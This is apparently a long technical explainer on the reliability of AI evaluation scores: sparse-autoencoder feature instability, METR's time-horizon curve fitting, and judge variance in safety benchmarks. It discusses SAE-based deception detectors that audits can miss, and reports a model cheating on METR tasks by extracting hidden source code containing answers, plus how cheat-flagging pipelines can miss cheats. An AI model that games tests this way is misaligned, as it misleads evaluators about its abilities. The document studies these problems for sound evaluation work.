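The SAE's encoder reads a list of activations h and gives every feature an activation of its own, which can't be negative. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that number and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give the standard training loss:

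loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the feature activations)

The squared distance penalizes a poor reconstruction, the sum penalizes heavy use of features, and α sets the balance between them. Horizontal and vertical features can reconstruct h = (3, 4) with activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct it with an activation of 5, so training favours that feature. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty on the sum and keeps only the k largest feature activations for each token.

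Evaluators can turn a feature into a score much as they would with a probe. Suppose an evaluator finds a feature that is active mostly when a model deceives a user. The evaluator can run the SAE on each new response, take the feature's highest activation on any token, and flag the response if that activation exceeds a threshold. But if another team retrains the SAE and no such feature appears, that team can't reproduce the score.

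### Matching features from two runs

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run has no special connection with feature 12 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features across runs by the cosine similarity of their directions. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner so that the average similarity is as high as possible.

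Suppose feature A has a cosine of 0.91 with X and 0.82 with Y, while feature B has 0.87 with X and 0 with Y. Both are closest to X, but only one can be paired with it. The algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X because that pairing totals 1.69, while the other totals 0.91.

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the features twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

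The choice of threshold can greatly change how many features count as shared. Suppose one dictionary contains the horizontal and vertical axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another contains the same axes turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both dictionaries span the same plane, and each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its best match. All the features count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, and none at 0.8.

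The two dictionaries can also give different scores for the same text. Take the activations (1, 2):

| Dictionary | Horizontal feature or its match | Vertical feature or its match | Length of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 2.12 | 0.71 | 2.24 |

Both reconstructions are exact. If the horizontal feature were the deception score and the alarm threshold were 1.5, the response would pass with one dictionary and fail with the other. A score based on the length of the whole reconstruction would be the same with both.

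Real dictionaries have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 is much harder to reach by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends comparing every stability score with the score for random dictionaries. In some runs with limited compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the chance level.

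### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

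Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap in features between seeds, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even when similar numbers of features were active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but their SAEs had smaller dictionaries and used the penalty. Braun and colleagues found that standard SAEs on GPT-2 learned similar features with different seeds, but SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output did not.

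A feature can have a clear description and still not reappear in another run. In one of Paulo and Belrose's runs, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in another run had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

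The amount of training data also changes the features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 29% of its features met the strict matching rule. For an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the share was 2%.

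Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, June 2026). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, because the dictionaries were only an eighth as large and the matching rule was looser. The rule compared only decoder directions and let several features match the same feature in another run.

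Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Design | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
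| JumpReLU (a learned minimum activation for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reconstructs. At similar numbers of active features, the steadier designs reconstructed less of it. Longer training didn't remove the instability of TopK, whose unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

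### What unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by switching some of them off. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one. Even so, removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones.

Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different things. Among features with good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. Typical unstable features responded to words starting with "Tro" or "Div", while some stable ones responded to the phrase "so as to" or to words expressing uncertainty. A deception feature would presumably have more in common with the stable group, but the comparison covers features in general, so this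 is a guess.

Many unstable features may come from the problem in the 45-degree example, where two runs find the same space but divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself more than they would by chance.

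In GPT-2, too, the space spanned by one run's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. This evidence is weaker than the artificial example suggests, because two spaces this large overlap a good deal anyway. The space's effective dimension was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

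The finding that stable features matter more has an important exception. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when they removed each one. In five of the ten models they tested, including GPT-2, two runs shared only 5% to 11% of their 50 most important features, compared with 47% to 63% of all features.

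These models have a few very large activations, so nearly all the variation lies along one direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature that points along it, or with several slanted features whose sideways parts cancel. To reconstruct a length of 10, one aligned feature needs an activation of 10, while two features slanted 45 degrees to either side need 7.07 each, or 14.1 in total. TopK doesn't penalize the larger total, so different runs can learn different slanted sets. Removing one slanted feature does a lot of damage because the sideways parts no longer cancel, and this makes the feature look important.

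Both studies can be right. Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency, across the whole dictionary, for important features to be more reproducible. The slanted features make up only about 1% of the dictionary, but in the affected models they fill the top of the ranking, where researchers often look first. The two Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, and their runs shared 87% and 92% of the top 50 features.

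### Making features more reproducible

Delisle and Tan improve stability by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top 50 features in common from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Adding a sparsity penalty to TopK also raised it on GPT-2, from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, so greater stability doesn't always reduce accuracy.

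In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (March 2026) penalized the SAE's weights instead of its activations by adding a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The decoder directions already had a fixed length, so in practice the penalty acted on the encoder. In tests on Pythia-70M with three seeds, the fraction of "alive" features strictly shared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Features counted as alive if their encoder and decoder directions still roughly agreed after training.

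The penalty also killed about 90% of the features. In the configuration Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, the number alive fell from 16,384 to 1,699. If the general percentages apply there, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 590, a much smaller gain than the rise in the percentage shared. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

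They also report that steering with a feature's direction produced the expected change in the model's text in 13.0% of trials for the penalized SAE, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. These rates include only features with a valid description. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalized SAE did. Counting the other 115 as failures would reduce the penalized SAE's rate to 8.0%, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

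Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAE runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should measure consistency routinely. It reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This average can't be compared directly with the share of features above a similarity threshold. If half the pairs had a cosine similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% of the features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

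### Single features and groups of features in a safety audit

Instability is most serious for an audit that relies on finding one particular feature. Some researchers had hoped that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let them verify that the model would never lie. If a deception feature appears in only 30% of SAE training runs, an auditor who trains one SAE has a 70% chance of missing it. With five independent runs, the chance of missing it is still 17%. Failing to find a deception feature in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't deceive.

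Keeping a copy of the SAE lets other teams reproduce the score, but the original choice of feature is still arbitrary. Even a closely matching feature from another run may behave differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed matched features from two image models and compared the effects on the models' output. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, the effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of matched pairs. Two features can point in the same direction but respond to different parts of an image.

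Instability matters less if the score depends on a group of features, because two runs can split the same space into different features and still reconstruct the same activations. An evaluator with labelled examples can also choose the best feature again after each run. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the best single feature for a given concept identified it about as accurately in SAEs trained on little data as in the reference SAE, even though few features matched. But equally accurate features can still classify the same examples differently, as retrained classifiers can.

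Safety evaluations provide little direct evidence for choosing between these views. Paulo and Belrose studied features on general text, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, and neither group tracked a deception or refusal score from one run to the next. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites negative results from Google DeepMind on a safety-relevant probing task, in line with another study in which SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary ones. Those results concern how well the scores work, not whether retraining changes them. A direct test would retrain the SAE with several seeds, select a deception feature by the same rule each time, and count how often the verdicts flip on a fixed set of responses.

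## Curve fitting in METR's task-length scores

Some scores need another step after every response has been graded. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, fits a curve to a model's passes and failures to calculate its *50% time horizon*, the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this score. Human time measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. AI agents usually finish much faster than people do.

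Version 1.1 of the test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals make timed attempts at most tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For the remaining tasks, METR mostly relies on an expert's estimate. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The model typically attempts each task six or eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

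### From passes and failures to hours

The curve gives the probability p that a model completes a task of length t:

p = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

The software fits h and β separately for each model. The 50% horizon is h, because the expression in brackets is zero when t = h, and sigmoid(0) is 0.5. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, which are p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. At 80% success the odds are 4, which gives

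80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β = 1 and about 1.7 hours when β = 0.7.

The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. One of the original paper's main authors warns in a later METR note that a model can improve on tasks it rarely completes and get a lower 80% horizon as a result. The extra successes flatten the fitted curve, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

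METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are near-copies of each other, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR calculates the uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap. The software randomly samples task families with replacement, does the same for tasks within each family and attempts within each task, then refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

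That interval mainly reflects how much the horizon might change with other tasks of the same kind, so it is wider than it should be for a rerun of the same tasks. When METR moved the original suite from one software package to another, Opus 4.5's horizon went from 289 to 270 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. But the interval is too narrow in one respect, because every refit uses the same type of curve and the same recorded task lengths.

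### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, the software also penalised large values of β². Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting noise. METR (2026), in a note on modelling choices published that month, describes the penalty as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly flatter than the data justified. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, although no tests were rerun.

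An invented example shows why recent models were affected most. Suppose a strong model passes two-thirds of tasks that take people about four hours, and the suite has few longer tasks. Any reasonable curve has to pass close to that point, where the odds of success are 2 to 1. The horizon is therefore about h = 4 × 2^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope. With a slope of 0.7, the horizon is 10.8 hours. If a penalty flattens the slope to 0.6, the horizon rises to 12.7 hours, because a flatter curve falls from 67% to 50% over a wider range of task lengths.

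If an older model passes half of the tasks that take ten minutes, and there are plenty of shorter and longer tasks, its 50% horizon is ten minutes whatever the slope of the fitted curve. For the weakest models, the flattening tended to shorten the horizon instead. The penalty also generally lowered 80% horizons, and correcting it changed these horizons more for earlier models.

### A better record and a lower score

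Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time of the note, 11 hours 59 minutes. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so few results constrain the long-task end of its curve, and results on short tasks can shift that end.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If the predicted chance of success is 99.9%, one failure adds −log(0.001), or about 6.9, to the loss that the fit minimizes. Ten attempts at tasks with a predicted chance of 50% add about the same amount in total. The fitting software can reduce this loss by flattening the curve.

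To see how much this mattered, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The reported horizons imply slopes of about 0.6 before the change and 0.9 after it, which give these predictions:

| Task length | Real record (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Altered record (h = 9 hours, β = 0.9) |
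|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |

Both fits used the same results on 16-hour tasks, but the predicted success rate on those tasks fell by nine points because of results on tasks that take a few minutes. Among the models tested, only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon for this reason.

METR then tried other defensible analyses, much like a small multiverse analysis that mostly changes one choice at a time. The table shows what they did to Opus 4.6:

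| Analysis | 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min | |
| Other curves | as low as about 8 h | up to −35% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h | −10% to −15% |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | −55% |

One of the other curves gives every model the same slope, which puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. METR tested each type of curve by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The shared slope predicted best on both measures of error, which is a good argument for using it. But those errors are averaged over many models and tasks, so they don't prove that 8 hours is more accurate for Opus 4.6, the one model at the edge of the suite.

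The drop on private tasks comes from very few results. Developers could in principle train on the 34 public tasks, so leaving them out is a reasonable precaution. Almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from the five that METR took from RE-Bench, a machine-learning research benchmark. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at that generally. If so, the high scores reflect real ability, but a handful of tasks still moved the horizon by nearly five hours. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5–10%.

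### How long a task takes people

The standard fit treats each task's length as exact, but METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are the most likely to be too long, just as the highest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. This tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

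The simplest remedy is to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Opus 4.6's horizon still stays above eight hours, so a few tasks with grossly overestimated lengths are unlikely to have produced the result. However, a ten-hour horizon estimated from tasks of at most eight hours is an extrapolation.

The noise correction in the table uses SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and projected the trend back to zero error. If doubling the variance of the error multiplies the horizon by 1.5, removing the error should divide it by 1.5, which would turn 12 hours into 8. The projection is very uncertain because doubling the variance sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

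The reductions in the table also overlap, so they can't be added together. With a shared slope, the noise correction lowers the horizon by only 6%. After the correction, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranges from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes across the four curve types for which one was reported.

Most of METR's alternatives lowered recent horizons, but other choices about human times raise them. The standard method ignores people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) takes these failed attempts into account, which raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis is by a pseudonymous blogger who had AI write practically all the code. In it, including the uncertainty in human times also widened the intervals by 14%. Using an arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make the human times about 25% longer.

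Growth rates are much less sensitive to these choices. The curve depends only on the ratio of horizon to task length, h/t, so if every task is 30% longer than recorded, every model's horizon is also 30% longer and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this with the public data.

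### Modelling choices and task selection

METR concludes that reasonable modelling choices generally leave a horizon inside its 95% interval, and that task selection is a larger source of uncertainty. The intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which for a 12-hour estimate means 6 to 24 hours. Each change in the table, made alone, keeps the estimate within that range. Combining private tasks with the noise correction gives 5 hours 20 minutes, just below it.

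There is strong evidence that task selection affects the scores. When METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, it also removed or revised some of the old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. This increased the ratio between the two models' horizons from 16 to 59. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random noise, because the software change made at the same time had little effect. More attempts at the same tasks would do little to reduce the effect of task selection, because GPT-5's results on many tasks don't vary between attempts. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results only on the rest.

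The modelling choices still matter when the interval is wide. The interval describes uncertainty in both directions, whereas a flawed penalty shifts strong models' horizons in the same direction every time. Two models' horizons could therefore differ by up to 20% solely because they were fitted with different versions of the software.

The claim also fits recent models better than some older ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on the same 228 tasks. They used the data to estimate how difficulty varies with human time, without assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model's success rate hardly falls across that range, so a small difference in success can move the 50% point a long way. Suppose a model passes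 52% of 3-minute tasks and 48% of 25-minute ones, which puts its horizon between 3 and 25 minutes. If its success rate were three percentage points higher throughout, its horizon would be longer than 25 minutes.

The new curves predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope version on all 12 measures, and the shared-slope version beat METR's standard fit on 11. The estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's original intervals. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 therefore represents much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

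### Runs in which the model cheated

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depends heavily on how these runs count:

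| Cheating runs count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The rows differ because they count cheating differently, not because of random error. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with four honest passes, three honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 57% if they are left out. A thousand more attempts would make each percentage more precise but would not bring the three closer together.

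The standard rule counts cheating runs as failures, so the score measures how often the model completes the task within the rules. This may understate its ability, since a model that cheated might have found an honest solution if the shortcut hadn't existed. Counting cheating runs as successes measures how often the model passes by any means. Leaving them out comes closest to measuring what the model could do without cheating, but only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving those runs out would keep the easier ones and inflate the score. For Sol, leaving them out also left several of the most informative long tasks with no runs.

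The number of cheats counted can also change with the pipeline. METR believes the agent's prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers then check them. A cheat that neither the language models nor the keyword searches flag counts as an ordinary success.

METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

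### Longer tasks

The suite was already running out of difficult tasks before Sol. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents a successor to these measurements, with a modelling method called MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful.

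Longer tasks should make the upper end of the curve depend less on failures at five-minute tasks. They are also harder to time, so errors in the estimated lengths may matter more. When researchers score the work themselves, their judgement becomes another source of variation. METR can't safely put horizons from the two suites on one trend line unless it scores some of the same models on both, as it did with 14 models when it last changed the tasks.

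## Dividing the variance among its causes and designing a steadier evaluation

METR varied both its task selection and its choice of curve, so it could tell that task selection adds more uncertainty to its horizons. Evaluators with a limited budget need the same kind of comparison for the rest of the pipeline, because adding test items does little to reduce the error if most of it comes from the judge.

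Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational testing in 1972, makes this comparison for several sources of error at once. The evaluator first runs a *crossed* experiment, in which every model answers every item with every prompt, and every judge scores every answer several times. Software then estimates a *variance component* for each source, the part of the variation in scores due to that source. The evaluator can use these components to predict the error of an untried design, such as one with twice as many items and half as many judges.

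In this invented example, two judges score the same answers from two models:

| | Judge 1, % safe | Judge 2, % safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 72 | 78 |
| Model B | 76 | 72 | 74 |
| Average | 80 | 72 | 76 |

Model A averages 2 points above the overall mean of 76, and judge 1 is 4 points more lenient than average. If those were the only effects, judge 1 would give A 82. The actual score is 84, and the extra 2 points are an *interaction*, meaning that judge 1 is especially lenient towards A. General leniency raises both models' scores equally, so it can't change which model leads, but an interaction can. Here, A leads by 8 points with judge 1 and ties with the other judge.

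The repeated scoring is necessary because, without it, a judge's settled view of one answer looks the same as random variation between runs.

### Predicting the error of another design

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives the formula for comparing models that answer the same items and face the same judges:

error variance = V(mi)/I + V(mj)/J + V(mij)/(I × J) + V(e)/(I × J × R)

I, J and R are the numbers of items, judges and runs. V(mi) is the model-by-item component, which is large if different items are hard for different models. V(mj) is the model-by-judge component from the example above. V(mij) covers a judge's view of one model's answer to one item, and V(e) is the variation between identical runs. An evaluator who also varies the models' prompts must add a model-by-prompt term, divided by the number of prompts.

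The model-by-judge term doesn't contain the number of items, so adding items can't reduce it. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, V(mi) is 0.04 and V(mj) is 0.0009, and ignore the other terms:

| Items | Judges | Judge calls per model | Error variance | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.0001 + 0.0009 | 0.032 | 0.088 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.00001 + 0.0009 | 0.030 | 0.084 |
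| 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 0.0001 + 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.055 |

Using ten times as many items reduces the standard error by only 0.002, and no number of items can bring it below 0.030. Adding two judges reduces it by 0.012 and costs far less. The last column is 1.96 × √2 times the standard error. If two models were equally good, their scores would differ by more than this amount only about 5% of the time.

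The *generalizability coefficient* compares the error with the real differences between models:

coefficient = V(m)/(V(m) + error variance)

where V(m) is the variance of the models' true scores. If V(m) is 0.0025, which means a standard deviation of 5 points, the three designs have coefficients of 0.71, 0.73 and 0.86. Researchers often want at least 0.8, which one judge can't reach here even with unlimited items, since 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0009) is 0.74. Like the intraclass correlation, the coefficient depends on what the evaluator tests. With models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the three-judge design would have a coefficient of 0.50, although its standard error would be the same.

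The formula leaves out the judges' general leniency, which cancels out when two models are compared but not when one model is compared with a fixed pass mark. If leniency has a variance of 0.0016 across judges, the standard error for 400 items rises from 0.032 to 0.051 with one judge, and from 0.020 to 0.031 with three.

The size of the error also depends on how broad the claim is. The formula treats each judge as one of many that the evaluator might have used. Someone who claims only that A beats B according to one named judge can drop the model-by-judge term, which makes the error smaller.

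### Judges' disagreement in a safety test

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, with which Messing is affiliated. Four models responded to 36 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. Messing dropped three responses, which left 141 prompt-response pairs. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each labelled every pair safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The labelling took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

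The judges called 94% of the items safe and agreed on most of them. Their disagreement over particular items, often about whether a refusal was adequate, still accounted for 43.9% of the variance. Variation between identical calls accounted for about 28%, and differences between items within a hazard category for about 18%. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

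Messing projected from these components that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, but would take nine times as many judge calls. Using all 120 combinations of judge, wording and repetition would cut it by only another 3%.

Messing also checked how often a 95% confidence interval from a single configuration contained the average over all 45 configurations, one for each combination of wording, judge and temperature. Ordinary intervals, which allow only for the sampling of items, contained it 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included the other variance components. The second figure may be a little optimistic, because the components came from the same data. Good coverage also doesn't mean that the judges' verdicts were right, because the target was their own average.

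The small effect of wording is consistent with the large prompt effects in earlier sections. Messing reworded only the judge's instructions, while the large effects came from changing the evaluated model's prompt, which changes its responses. When Li and colleagues varied that prompt and other settings, the settings explained at least as much variance as the choice of model on three of four benchmarks. In a separate experiment with MMLU, Messing reworded the evaluated models' prompts, and wording alone explained only 0.5% of the variance. But those rewordings kept the multiple-choice format, and changing the format moved sycophancy scores by almost 20 points in Gringras's study. The rewordings were probably also more alike than prompts from different research teams would be, because a language model wrote them.

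A component's share of the variance in single verdicts can differ greatly from its share of the variance in an average score. Suppose that item-by-judge disagreement has a variance of 44 units, and an interaction between wording and judge has a variance of 1. With 141 items, one wording and one judge, the item-by-judge disagreement adds only 44/141, or about 0.31, to the variance of the average, while the interaction adds its full 1 unit because it shifts every item's score by the same amount.

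In Messing's data, the wording-by-judge interaction accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in verdicts. But in a simulation based on the safety results, it made up 46% of the variance that a developer could exploit by choosing a favourable configuration. So although wording contributes less than 5% of the variance in single verdicts, that isn't a good reason to test only one wording.

The 43.9% also depends on the scale. The share rises to 87% on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds), which gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. For example, going from 50% to 53% safe multiplies the odds by 1.13, while going from 94% to 97% roughly doubles them. Item-by-judge disagreement is the largest component on both scales, but neither percentage would apply to a test with a different share of unsafe responses.

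Messing used 24 of the items to test whether better judges would disagree less. The share was 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 23.8% for the original three judges. Messing concludes that differences in capability can't explain the disagreement. That is plausible, but the original judges' share was 43.9% on the full set, so figures from 24 items are very rough.

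### How many items and judges a benchmark needs

Messing's components describe verdicts on a pool of responses from four models. A benchmark usually has to tell models apart, and Anand's study, from September 2026, measured how well judges do that. It tested 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges scored the systems' responses from 0 to 5, three times each. The items came from three tests of general chat quality (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set of items that Anand selected because systems' scores on them varied widely.

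Three of the nine judges were included only to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an old model, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. Anand therefore treats the other six as the main panel. In the table, the ceiling is the highest coefficient one judge could reach with unlimited items, and the number of judges is how many are needed for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

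| Items | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, all nine | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected to separate systems | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |

A benchmark's ceiling depends on which judges the evaluator considers acceptable. With current judges, one judge is enough for two of the four item sets. These figures are for chat quality, so a safety evaluator can reuse the method but not the number of judges.

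The scoring instructions mattered as much as the panel. When Anand replaced the general 0-to-5 instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a 1-to-10 scale and include reference answers for some questions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same items, systems and judges. The number of judges needed fell from 18 to three.

Asking judges which of two responses was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, although that test covered only 11 systems. With this method, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so the evaluator has to balance out the order effect.

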